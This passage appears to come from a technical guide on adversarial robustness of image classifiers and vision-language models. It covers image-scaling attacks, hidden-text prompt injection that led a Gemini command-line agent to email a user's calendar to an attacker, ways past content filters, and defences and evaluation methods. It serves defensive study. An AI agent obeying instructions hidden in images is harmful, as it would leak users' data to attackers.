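### Kernel width and shrinking ratio

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when a shrinking method is vulnerable. The software computes each pixel in the small image from a window of pixels, called the kernel, in the large one. It moves the kernel across the large image in steps equal to the shrinking ratio, the old width divided by the new one. If the steps are longer than the kernel is wide, the software skips the pixels between one window and the next.

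For a square picture with kernel width σ and shrinking ratio β, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most σ²/β². The table applies this formula to the kernel widths in OpenCV and TensorFlow:

| Method | Kernel width | Pixels read at ratio 4, at most | Pixels read at ratio 8, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% |
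| Area averaging | Same as the ratio | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can lower these shares by uploading a larger picture. Doubling its width and height cuts the share to a quarter of its previous value for every method with a fixed kernel.

Pillow, another widely used image library, widens its bilinear and bicubic kernels as the scaling ratio grows, so neither method skips pixels. Its nearest-neighbour method does skip pixels, as in the other libraries. Because bilinear scaling differs between libraries, a test report should name the library and version as well as the method. Quiring and colleagues examined OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow 1.14, and other versions may behave differently.

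They tested the theory on 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with ratios from 2 to 10. With nearly every method in all three libraries, the attack produced a small image that the classifier labelled as the target. The exception was Pillow's bilinear method, where it worked for 87% of pairs. They then asked 36 people what they could see in altered pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people noticed only the source image once the ratio was above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, people always noticed the target too, because the attacker had to change too many pixels.

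### From wrong labels to hidden instructions

A vision-language model can read text in a picture and may follow it as if the user had typed it. This is called prompt injection. A resizing attack makes prompt injection harder to detect because the text may become readable only in the shrunken copy, which the user never sees.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* on several products already in use, including the command-line tool, web interface and programming interface for Google's Gemini; Vertex AI Studio; Google Assistant on an Android phone; and the AI agent Genspark. In the most serious example, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture, and the tool emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. That also required a second weakness, a configuration that approved such actions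 without asking the user. Trail of Bits didn't report how often the attack succeeded.

*Chameleon* (2025) describes an attack that adjusts each image according to the model's responses. It reports a success rate of 84.5% against one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for attacks that didn't adapt. Limiting repeated queries would probably make the adaptive attack less effective.

A more recent study found a much narrower danger. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and fixed them before testing them on four commercial models. An attack counted as successful if the model didn't report the hidden text in the full-size picture but did report it after shrinking. The average success rate depended heavily on the final size:

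| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The highest figure comes from a deliberate stress test at 64 pixels a side, far smaller than the 224 that many image classifiers use. Zhao and colleagues defined success by the models' output, and don't claim that people couldn't see the text in the full-size pictures.

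An AI agent that reads hidden text may not act on it. In tests with agents that operate web pages, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases with these pictures, compared with 37% with pictures from another method. Its rate of harmful actions was only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% (12 and 7 cases out of 300). GPT-4o took harmful actions in 3.7% of cases, compared with 1.7%. These counts are too small to measure the increases precisely, but they don't suggest that the pictures could reliably control either agent.

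### Different pictures, identical inputs

Shrinking an image can also keep the model from detecting a change that people can see. Suppose one row of four pixels has the values 200, 200, 200, 200 and another has 220, 180, 220, 180. The first is plain and the second is striped, but area averaging turns each row into a single pixel with the value 200, so the model can't tell them apart.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, built whole pictures on this principle. In one pair, the first picture contains three marks and the second contains two, but after shrinking they are identical bit for bit. Any model must therefore treat them alike, so it can't average better than 50% on the pair when asked how many marks there are, however well it was trained. This guarantees an invariance error, in which the model's answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

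The extra mark consists of fine stripes whose effects cancel when the software shrinks the picture. For bicubic shrinking by half, the smallest such pattern changes four neighbouring columns of pixels by 1, −3, 3 and −1 brightness steps. Multiplying all four numbers by the same factor makes the mark easier to see without affecting the small image. The cancellation has to be exact in the software's whole-number arithmetic. When Cakiroglu and colleagues designed patterns with decimals and then rounded them, all 72 attempts failed.

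The researchers built 45 image pairs for three vision-language models, and every pair produced identical inputs. None of 147 control attempts did. They also examined 20 bicubic preprocessing set-ups and could construct such pairs for the 17 that shrank images by a whole-number ratio. They proved that their method couldn't work for the other three, whose ratios weren't whole numbers.

The attack is more limited in practice than the proof might suggest. Photographs are seldom an exact multiple of a model's input size, although an attacker can choose the size of an upload. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark pictures to suit the method, they got 48 working pairs, and the added marks were clearly legible in only 8. The method can hide a mark from the model, but it doesn't let the attacker control the image the model receives, for example by replacing a sheep with a wolf.

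### Averaging every pixel

Area averaging is the most direct defense against the original attack because it gives every pixel the same weight. An attacker would have to blacken all eight pixels in the row to turn it into 0, 0, and people would see a black row.

Quiring and colleagues designed attacks specifically for area averaging. All of them produced the target's label after shrinking, but they overwrote so much of the source that the researchers could see parts of the target in every picture. Most pictures needed about half their pixels changed, and the least altered needed 28%.

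The evidence that the attack fails is slightly weaker when the attacker picks a source that already resembles the target. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if it scored below 15 decibels on a standard measure of similarity, but the best 100 of these pairs averaged 16. They therefore relied on their own inspection of the pictures to conclude that this attack also fails, since their tests with other viewers didn't cover area averaging.

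Averaging also leaves traces of the attack. In the row of eight pixels, it returned 150 where an unaltered row would have given 200. Quiring and colleagues found that these traces didn't make the classifier return the attacker's chosen label, but it didn't always return the correct label either. This matters for a content filter if any "safe" label would let a prohibited picture through. Averaging is slower than nearest-neighbour and can blur details, so an operator who switches to it should measure accuracy on unaltered images again.

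Trail of Bits objects that choosing the least vulnerable shrinking method isn't a robust defence. The 2020 experiments are good evidence against this objection for attacks that rely on skipped pixels, but the objection is stronger for hidden text. In a separate defence test by Zhao and colleagues, 68% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 67% with area averaging. The text in their pictures forms a coarse pattern that averaging preserves, so these attacks don't depend on skipped pixels.

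Different images can also become identical after averaging, as the striped row shows. Cakiroglu and colleagues could build images that matched exactly after Pillow's version of area averaging, at every ratio for which they had reconstructed its arithmetic. Averaging can stop an attacker from choosing what the model sees, but the attacker can still add something that people see and the model doesn't.

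### Repairing the sampled pixels

An operator who has to keep a vulnerable shrinking method can repair the picture before shrinking it. The software works out which pixels the method will read from the method and the output size, both of which are known. It then replaces each of those pixels with the median of nearby pixels that the method won't read. In the row of eight, both black pixels become 200, so the small image is 200, 200, as it would have been without the attack. Unlike general input filters, which smooth the whole picture, this repair changes only the pixels that the method reads.

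Quiring and colleagues found that the median filter stopped every existing attack they tried and restored the source image's label in at least 99.6% of cases. It also kept the label of at least 98.9% of unaltered images. A faster version, which copies a random neighbouring pixel instead of calculating the median, restored the label in 88.1% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the library and method.

 

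An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change the neighbouring pixels too. In tests of this adaptive attack, the filter blocked the attack until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels around each sampled point, and even changing 20% left obvious marks. The amount of computation the filter needs grows with the square of the shrinking ratio, but it still took far less time than running the classifier.

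*Decamouflage* (2020) argues that such preventive measures aren't compatible with existing shrinking methods and reduce image quality. The first objection applies to replacing the shrinking method, but not to the filter, which runs before the existing method. The second is fair for the random filter, but the median filter changed the label of at most about 1% of unaltered pictures.

*Adversarial RAW* (2022) describes an attack that alters the raw data from a camera's sensor before the camera's software turns it into a picture. The paper concludes that average and median filters are "not necessarily reliable" against this attack, because a defence must also recover the original content. Few people who upload photographs to a service control its cameras, so this objection matters mainly for systems with their own sensors. Hidden text is a more common concern, and Zhao and colleagues' attack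 still succeeded 67% of the time against an ordinary median filter.

### Detecting altered pictures

Detection can alert an operator to an attempted attack, which prevention does not do. It can also find altered images in a training set, or protect a closed product whose downscaling method the operator can't change.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared two approaches to detection. The first looks for peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves. Regularly spaced alterations create these peaks at predictable places. The second compares the picture with a repaired copy, or with a copy that the software has shrunk and enlarged again.

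They set each detector to raise false alarms on about 1% of unaltered training pictures, then tested it on equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be 50% accurate. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates:

| Detector | Accuracy, whole image replaced | Accuracy, small patch added | Small patches caught |
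|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of spectrum peaks from expected places | 100% | 81.0% | 63% |
| Strength of the spectrum at expected places | 99.9% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 50.2% | 1% |
| Comparison of sampled pixels, area by area | 96.5% | 76.4% | 54% |
| Colour histogram, from Xiao and colleagues (2019) | 98.9% | 50.4% | 2% |
| Count of spectrum peaks, from *Decamouflage* | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

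Replacing the whole image is easy to detect, but replacing a small patch, such as adding the trigger for a backdoor, is much harder to detect. The paper's area-by-area methods caught only slightly more than half of these local attacks. The paper describes them as catching at least three in four, but that figure is their accuracy, which also counts the unaltered images they correctly passed.

For whole-image attacks, the two spectrum methods raised no false alarms. But the test included only about 290 unaltered images, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million unaltered images a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

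The spectrum methods also fail against an attacker who plans for them. Adding extra peaks made the pictures somewhat duller but cut the accuracy of the peak-distance method to 62%, while 99% of the altered pictures still produced the target's label. The researchers expect comparison with a repaired or enlarged copy to work better against such attackers, who can't hide the difference without making the alteration visible. They infer this from how the methods work and from the earlier filter tests, and did not test it with a new attack. They acknowledge that an attacker might evade the area-by-area methods by spreading a trigger over several areas. They recommend using both approaches together, alongside prevention.

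Hidden text needs a different detector. Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard has a model read the full-size picture and nine smaller copies, and rejects the picture if text appears consistently only in the small ones. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after one round of adapting the attack to the detector. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The model must also read ten images per upload, and the paper doesn't report how long this takes.

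### Limiting size and showing the result

The simplest precaution is to accept only images that already match the model's input size. This suits a factory camera with a fixed format but not a service that accepts photographs from phones. Such a service can still reduce the risk by limiting image size. If the model takes 224 pixels a side and the service refuses anything over 448, each side shrinks by at most a factor of 2, and bilinear and bicubic kernels can cover every pixel. Nearest-neighbour scaling would still skip three pixels in four at that factor.

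The exact resizing ratio matters as well as the maximum. Quiring, Müller and Rieck note that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour scaling when the ratio is an odd whole number, whatever method the operator selected. An attacker who can choose the upload size can exploit this, so testers should include images three and five times the model's input size. A limit of 448 pixels excludes those ratios but still allows shrinking by exactly half, one of the ratios at which Cakiroglu and colleagues built identical inputs.

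Keeping the preprocessing settings secret offers little protection. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred these settings for deployed vision-language models from the models' answers alone.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions instead of shrinking images. If a service must shrink them, it should show users exactly what the model receives, including in command-line tools. The preview protects someone who unknowingly passes on another person's altered picture, but it doesn't help when the uploader is the attacker, since it would only confirm that the attack had worked. A moderation service should therefore show its human reviewers the small image next to the original.

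A preview is reliable only if it doesn't shrink the picture again. Xiao and colleagues found in 2019 that their sheep image also turned into a wolf when several web browsers displayed it at a smaller size, so a preview could differ from both the upload and the model's input. In an automated system, there may be nobody to check the preview. Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence for AI agents to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. This requirement would have stopped the calendar theft even if the hidden text had reached the model.

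## Measuring how far reliability falls

The robust accuracy measured in a test is only an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy. If an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the tester may have used the wrong attack, and much of the test procedure is meant to tell these two cases apart.

### The procedure in order

1. Fix the test set and the complete pipeline. Draw the images at random from pictures that the developers didn't use for training or tuning, and freeze the decoder, resizing, normalising, model, defences and alarm threshold.
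2. Record clean accuracy, for each class as well as overall.
3. Run random alterations as a baseline, within the limits set for the attacker.
4. Run worst-case attacks on the complete pipeline, including attacks designed for its particular defences.
5. Raise the budget in steps until accuracy collapses.
6. Combine the results image by image, so that an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack on it.
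7. Report the uncertainty, along with the settings of every attack.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend most of these steps in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They note that papers differ on how to treat images the classifier gets wrong before any attack. These images lower robust accuracy, but counting them in the attack success rate makes the attack look stronger than it is.

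The random baseline measures how often accidental changes to an image would cause errors. It can't replace the attacks, because a million random tests of a system that fails once in a billion would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The baseline also helps check that the attacks work properly. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns per image. If any of them causes an error that the optimised attack missed, the attack needs fixing.

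### Raising the budget

Accuracy should fall, or at least not rise, as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If it rises, the attack is faulty. Accuracy should also eventually reach zero, since an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one from another class. If it levels off at 30%, the attack has probably stopped working.

On MNIST, the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can make a classifier correctly withstand larger changes on most digits. At the far end of the curve, where the changes are largest, many correct labels will have changed, so the results there are useful for checking the attack but don't measure danger. The same applies to other manipulations, where the budget might be a range of contrast, a share of the picture covered or a range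 of stroke widths.

At each budget, the tester should also double the number of attack steps. If accuracy falls further, the first run was too short. Carlini and colleagues found that, for photographs with a budget of 8 brightness levels, white-box attacks generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

### Combining attacks

Suppose a tester separately changes the brightness, thins the strokes and deletes pixels in 1,000 images, and each manipulation causes 200 errors, leaving 80% of the images correctly classified. If all three cause errors on the same 200 images, an attacker who can choose the manipulation for each image still leaves 80% correct. If they cause errors on three separate groups of 200, only 40% remain correct. If the errors overlap only by chance, about 51% remain correct (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

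The average is 80% in every case, so the tester can't use it to tell which case applies. The tester has to record the results for each image and count the images that are still classified correctly under all three manipulations. An attacker may need up to three tries per image to find a manipulation that works. Applying several manipulations to the same image could lower accuracy further, as Laidlaw and Feizi's combined colour and pixel attack did.

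### How precise the result is

For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, this gives 70% ± 2.8 percentage points, or roughly 67% to 73%. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many images.

The interval accounts only for chance in which images ended up in the test set. It doesn't account for the attack being weak, and a stronger one could push accuracy far below 67%. It also doesn't account for users uploading different kinds of images from those in the test set.

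Comparing two classifiers on the same images requires a different calculation, because the margin of error depends on how many images only one of them gets right. Suppose one gets 700 of 1,000 right under attack and the other gets 720. If only the first is right on 30 images and only the second on 50, the difference is 20 images, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(30 + 50), or 18. The second classifier's lead is then probably real, even though their separate intervals overlap. If the counts are instead 150 and 170, the margin of error is 35 and the lead could easily be chance.

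### When the attacker can try again

If an attack that works 2% of the time is tried 50 times independently, the chance that every try fails is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

Whether repeated tries are independent depends on the classifier. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same file, so an attacker gains nothing by resending an image that didn't fool it. A classifier that adds random noise to each image can give a different answer each time. A robust accuracy of 98% could therefore mean that 2% of images are always misclassified, or that every image is misclassified 2% of the time. The second case is much better for an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified, because they can resend it until it works.

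An attacker can sometimes beat a randomised defence just by resending the same image until the returned label is wrong. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The paper tests randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Even with the recommended 100 copies, the classifier was less robust to repeated tries when it drew new noise for each request than when it used the same noise every time.

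A test report should therefore state how many tries the attacker had and, for a randomised classifier, how often each image fails. A service that blocks senders after a few rejected uploads faces a smaller risk than the 64% suggests.

### Errors by class and at the alarm threshold

Overall accuracy can hide a rise in the only error an attacker cares about. Suppose a content filter is tested on 900 harmless and 100 prohibited pictures. Before the attack, it passes 891 of the harmless ones and flags 95 of the prohibited ones, so its accuracy is 98.6%. The attacker alters only the prohibited pictures and gets 55 more of them through. Accuracy falls only to 93.1%, but the share of prohibited pictures the filter misses rises from 5% to 60%.

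The 60% figure comes from only 100 prohibited images, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points. Narrowing that to ±2.8 points would take nearly 1,200 prohibited images, more than a test set with the same mix as ordinary uploads will usually contain.

Many services raise an alarm when a label's confidence passes a threshold, rather than acting on the label with the highest score. Suppose an attack lowers a picture's "prohibited" confidence from 0.95 to 0.7. The top label hasn't changed, so a standard test counts the attack as a failure, but the picture gets past a service that raises an alarm only above 0.8. If the threshold is 0.2, an attack that stops as soon as the top label changes counts as a success, but it may leave a confidence of 0.49 and still set off the alarm. The tester should therefore make the attack aim for the threshold that the service uses.

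Lowering the threshold catches more altered pictures but also flags more harmless ones. The report should give both error rates at the chosen threshold, before and after the attack. For classifiers that can reject an image, Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off at every threshold. If the attacker's goal is to cause false alarms, as in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, the test should also attack images from the harmless class.

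### False robustness

A classifier shows false robustness when harmful changes exist within the budget but the attacks in the test don't find them. There are three common causes:

| Cause | Why the attack fails | Signs | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked gradients | The slopes are zero, missing or misleading | A black-box attack or random search finds errors that the white-box attack misses; one step does more harm than many | Approximate the blocking step; transfer images from an undefended copy |
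| Randomness | Each slope reflects one random draw | Results vary between runs; resending an image eventually works | Average the slopes over many draws; fix the randomness and attack again |
| Weak attack | It has too few steps, a poor step size or an unsuitable loss | More steps or new starting points lower accuracy; accuracy never reaches zero | Change the settings; check that the attack beats an undefended model |

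*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a way to get past defences that block gradients. Converting a picture to pure black and white, for example, blocks most small changes, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker runs the image through the real defence but calculates the gradients as if the defence had left the image unchanged. These gradients are slightly wrong but usually good enough over many steps.

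When a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the slopes over many random draws before each step. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with new noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% when it always used the same one. They conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. But the attack may also have been less effective against changing noise, which would make the 88% too high. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites 2025 work in which the protection from this type of defence collapsed once the attack calculated the slopes correctly and sampled enough random draws.

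Ordinary adversarial training can have the same problem. Talluri cites another 2025 paper in which TRADES, the training method that Laidlaw and Feizi attacked, blocked gradients under some settings.

A classifier that shows no signs of blocked gradients isn't necessarily robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five such signs and says they may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence of robustness.

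### AutoAttack

Many false results come from testers choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | How it works | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps |
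| APGD with a new loss, targeted | The same, aimed at particular wrong classes | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB, targeted | Searches for the smallest change that flips the label | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step twice the size of the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. Whenever it halves the step, it restarts from the best image found so far. This schedule lets it search the whole range of allowed changes before refining the result.

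The usual loss depends on confidences, which give almost no slope in very confident networks, as Carlini and Wagner found. Like them, Croce and Hein base their new loss on the scores instead:

loss = −(margin)/(highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 12, 9 and 6 and the first class is correct, the new loss is −3/6 = −0.5, and the network's confidence is about 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change any label or the new loss, but it raises the confidence to 100% within the computer's precision, so the slope of the usual loss becomes zero. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 79.7% under APGD with the usual loss and 41.2% with the new one.

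Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. The other model's result differed from the reported figure by 0.03 points. For randomised models, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of the attack and reported the mean and spread of robust accuracy over five runs. One randomised model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

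A network called k-winners-take-all shows why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the scores jump. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB caused no additional errors, leaving accuracy at the clean figure of 79.3%, while the two versions of APGD lowered it to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.4%, a clear sign of blocked gradients. The network classified only 18.5% of images correctly under all four attacks.

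That figure was still too high. RobustBench now lists the same model at 7.4% robust accuracy, after an attack that restarted Square Attack 30 times. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack.

### Why adaptive attacks are still necessary

AutoAttack runs the same four methods on every classifier, so a defence can defeat it by interfering with those methods, perhaps by accident. For an adaptive attack, testers study the defence and design the attack to defeat it.

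*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet the new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence. The original testers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler. They targeted the complete system or its one essential part, and used a loss that rises only when the image gets closer to causing an error. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

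*MeanSparse* (2024) describes an add-on for networks that have already had adversarial training. The add-on compares each value inside the network with that value's average over the training images. If the two are close, it replaces the value with the average. Small changes within that range then have no effect, which is meant to block an attacker's perturbation. However, the gradient in that range is also zero, so an attack that follows gradients may miss a slightly larger change that would get through.

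RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest known result separately. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 brightness steps, a network with MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under APGD with BPDA. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy by 1.57 points under AutoAttack, but the lower result is 0.61 points below the original network's score.

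Two other entries show the same reversal:

| Add-on | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The neural ODE block passes the network's internal values through a differential equation. It failed against images prepared using the network without the block, a transfer attack that any tester could run. The loss of 0.61 points removes the evidence that MeanSparse helped the first network, but it isn't good evidence that MeanSparse does harm, because each accuracy, measured on 10,000 test images, has an interval of about ±0.9 points. In the other two rows, the add-on seems to have made the network worse.

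Anyone evaluating an add-on should attack the network with and without it, and also test whether adversarial images made using the network without the add-on fool the network with it.

### Testing every budget

Which model is most robust can depend on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single budget by using minimum-perturbation attacks, which give robust accuracy at every budget from the same run. They combine several such attacks and keep the smallest successful change to each image. They divide queries among the attacks by repeatedly adding those that most improve the overall result for the computation they require.

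The attack combinations were chosen using 17 models and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model and up to 12,000 queries per image. At the standard L2 budgets, they did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test models and left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. At the standard L∞ budgets, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models, and AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average. AutoAttack therefore remains a sound choice for a test at one of the usual L∞ budgets, while the new method is better for L2 or for a whole curve of accuracy against budget.

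Model rankings depended heavily on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Some of these moves may be due to chance, since 1,000 images are too few to separate models with similar accuracies. Rankings also depended on the norm. The model that ranked first for L∞ over the whole curve ranked 13th for L0 and 16th for L2.

The method can also save computation. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so Scionis and colleagues would reject a new model without further tests if it does worse after 4,000 queries than an established model does after 12,000. This is sensible for screening, but a stronger attack could later lower the established model's curve too.

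All the attacks in their collection use gradients. They acknowledge that the collection can't reliably test defences that block gradients, so a tester should add at least one black-box attack.

### Testing many kinds of attack

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included small pixel changes, ReColorAdv's colour changes, shifts in pixel position and elastic warping. None of the models was trained on all nine kinds.

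To compare easy and hard attacks fairly, Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a reference network trained against that attack, then multiplied by 100. The highest average score was 67.76. A model's worst-case score is its lowest over the 180 attacks, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since the reference network can't be more than 100% accurate, that model's accuracy under its worst attack was at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

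This worst case uses one attack for the whole test set. An attacker who chose the best attack for each image would do at least as much harm. The score depends on the strongest settings in the list, so testers who copy this approach should have people check that images altered at those settings still match their labels.

A buyer who saw only average scores would miss how poorly the models did in the worst case. Extra training images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the models became more vulnerable to elastic warping. Even the best model against that attack scored only 38.48.

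### Judging someone else's report

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. These questions are still a quick way to find a test that can't support its conclusions:

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Does the threat model fit the service? | The report gives a norm and a budget but no attacker's goal |
| Did the tester attack the complete pipeline? | The attack skipped the resizing, a defence or the alarm threshold |
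| Did people check the altered images? | The budget is large and nobody confirmed the labels |
| Is clean accuracy there, by class? | The report gives only the attack success rate |
| How does the attack compare with random changes? | There is no baseline, or random changes did more harm |
| Does accuracy reach zero at large budgets? | The report covers one budget, or the curve levels off |
| Did more steps and new starting points change the result? | The report gives no settings, or used only FGSM |
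| Did the tester run a black-box attack and a transfer attack? | All the attacks follow the same gradients |
| Did someone design an attack for this defence? | AutoAttack is the only test of a new defence |
| How did the tester combine the results? | The report averages over attacks, or gives each one separately |
| How many images and tries were there? | A lead of one point rests on a few hundred images |
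| Can others repeat the test? | The code, model or list of test images is missing |

Checking a defence can take much longer without its code. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-examined published defences and found that rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them. A buyer who can't get the code should at least ask for the altered images and the classifier's answers to them, which are enough to recalculate the error rates and check the labels.

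## Defences and what they cost

A developer can train the classifier on attacked images, filter images before classifying them, prove that small changes can't alter a label, or add checks around the model. Each approach protects against some manipulations but not others. All of them reduce accuracy or take extra computing or staff time, and most of this burden falls on people who never attack the classifier.

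### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered each image in the most harmful way allowed:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ is the network with those weights, and the average runs over training images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. FDROP could solve a problem of this kind exactly, but only for deleted features and a linear classifier. For a neural network, developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD:

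1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on them, usually for ten steps, against the network as it currently stands.
2. Keep the correct labels and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
3. Attack the next batch afresh, because the adjusted network has different weak points.

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Many developers use TRADES, which splits the loss into one term for unaltered images and another for attacked ones, and lets them choose how to weight the two.

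Training for longer can make a network less accurate on attacked images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) plots a small network's accuracy on attacked test images. The accuracy peaked just after 100 epochs (passes through the training data), when the training procedure first reduced the size of its weight adjustments, and then fell significantly as training continued. Developers therefore need to attack a separate set of images during training so that they can stop at the peak.

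### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy when each colour value may change by up to 8 of 255 steps. The table shows the most robust entry for selected years, using the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has measured for each network:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Best from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
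| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. The network that Bartoldson's team trained with 300 million synthetic images in 2024 still had the highest robust accuracy in April 2026, but an attacker within the budget could make it misclassify more than a quarter of the test images.

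To estimate how far this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula to the results. With images of perfect quality it has the form

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off at about 90%. Getting to human level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The record-setting network took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the curve to nearly a billion times as much computation.

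The estimate extends a curve a very long way, and the curve describes one family of networks trained by one method. In the same paper, better settings helped a network with 79 million weights reach 71.59%, beating the 70.69% of a predecessor with 267 million weights and the same training budget. The estimate is good evidence that more computation alone won't solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out a new method doing better.

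The human check of this network's failures, described earlier, gave a similar ceiling of 90.46%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation assumes the three team members would have classified every other image correctly.

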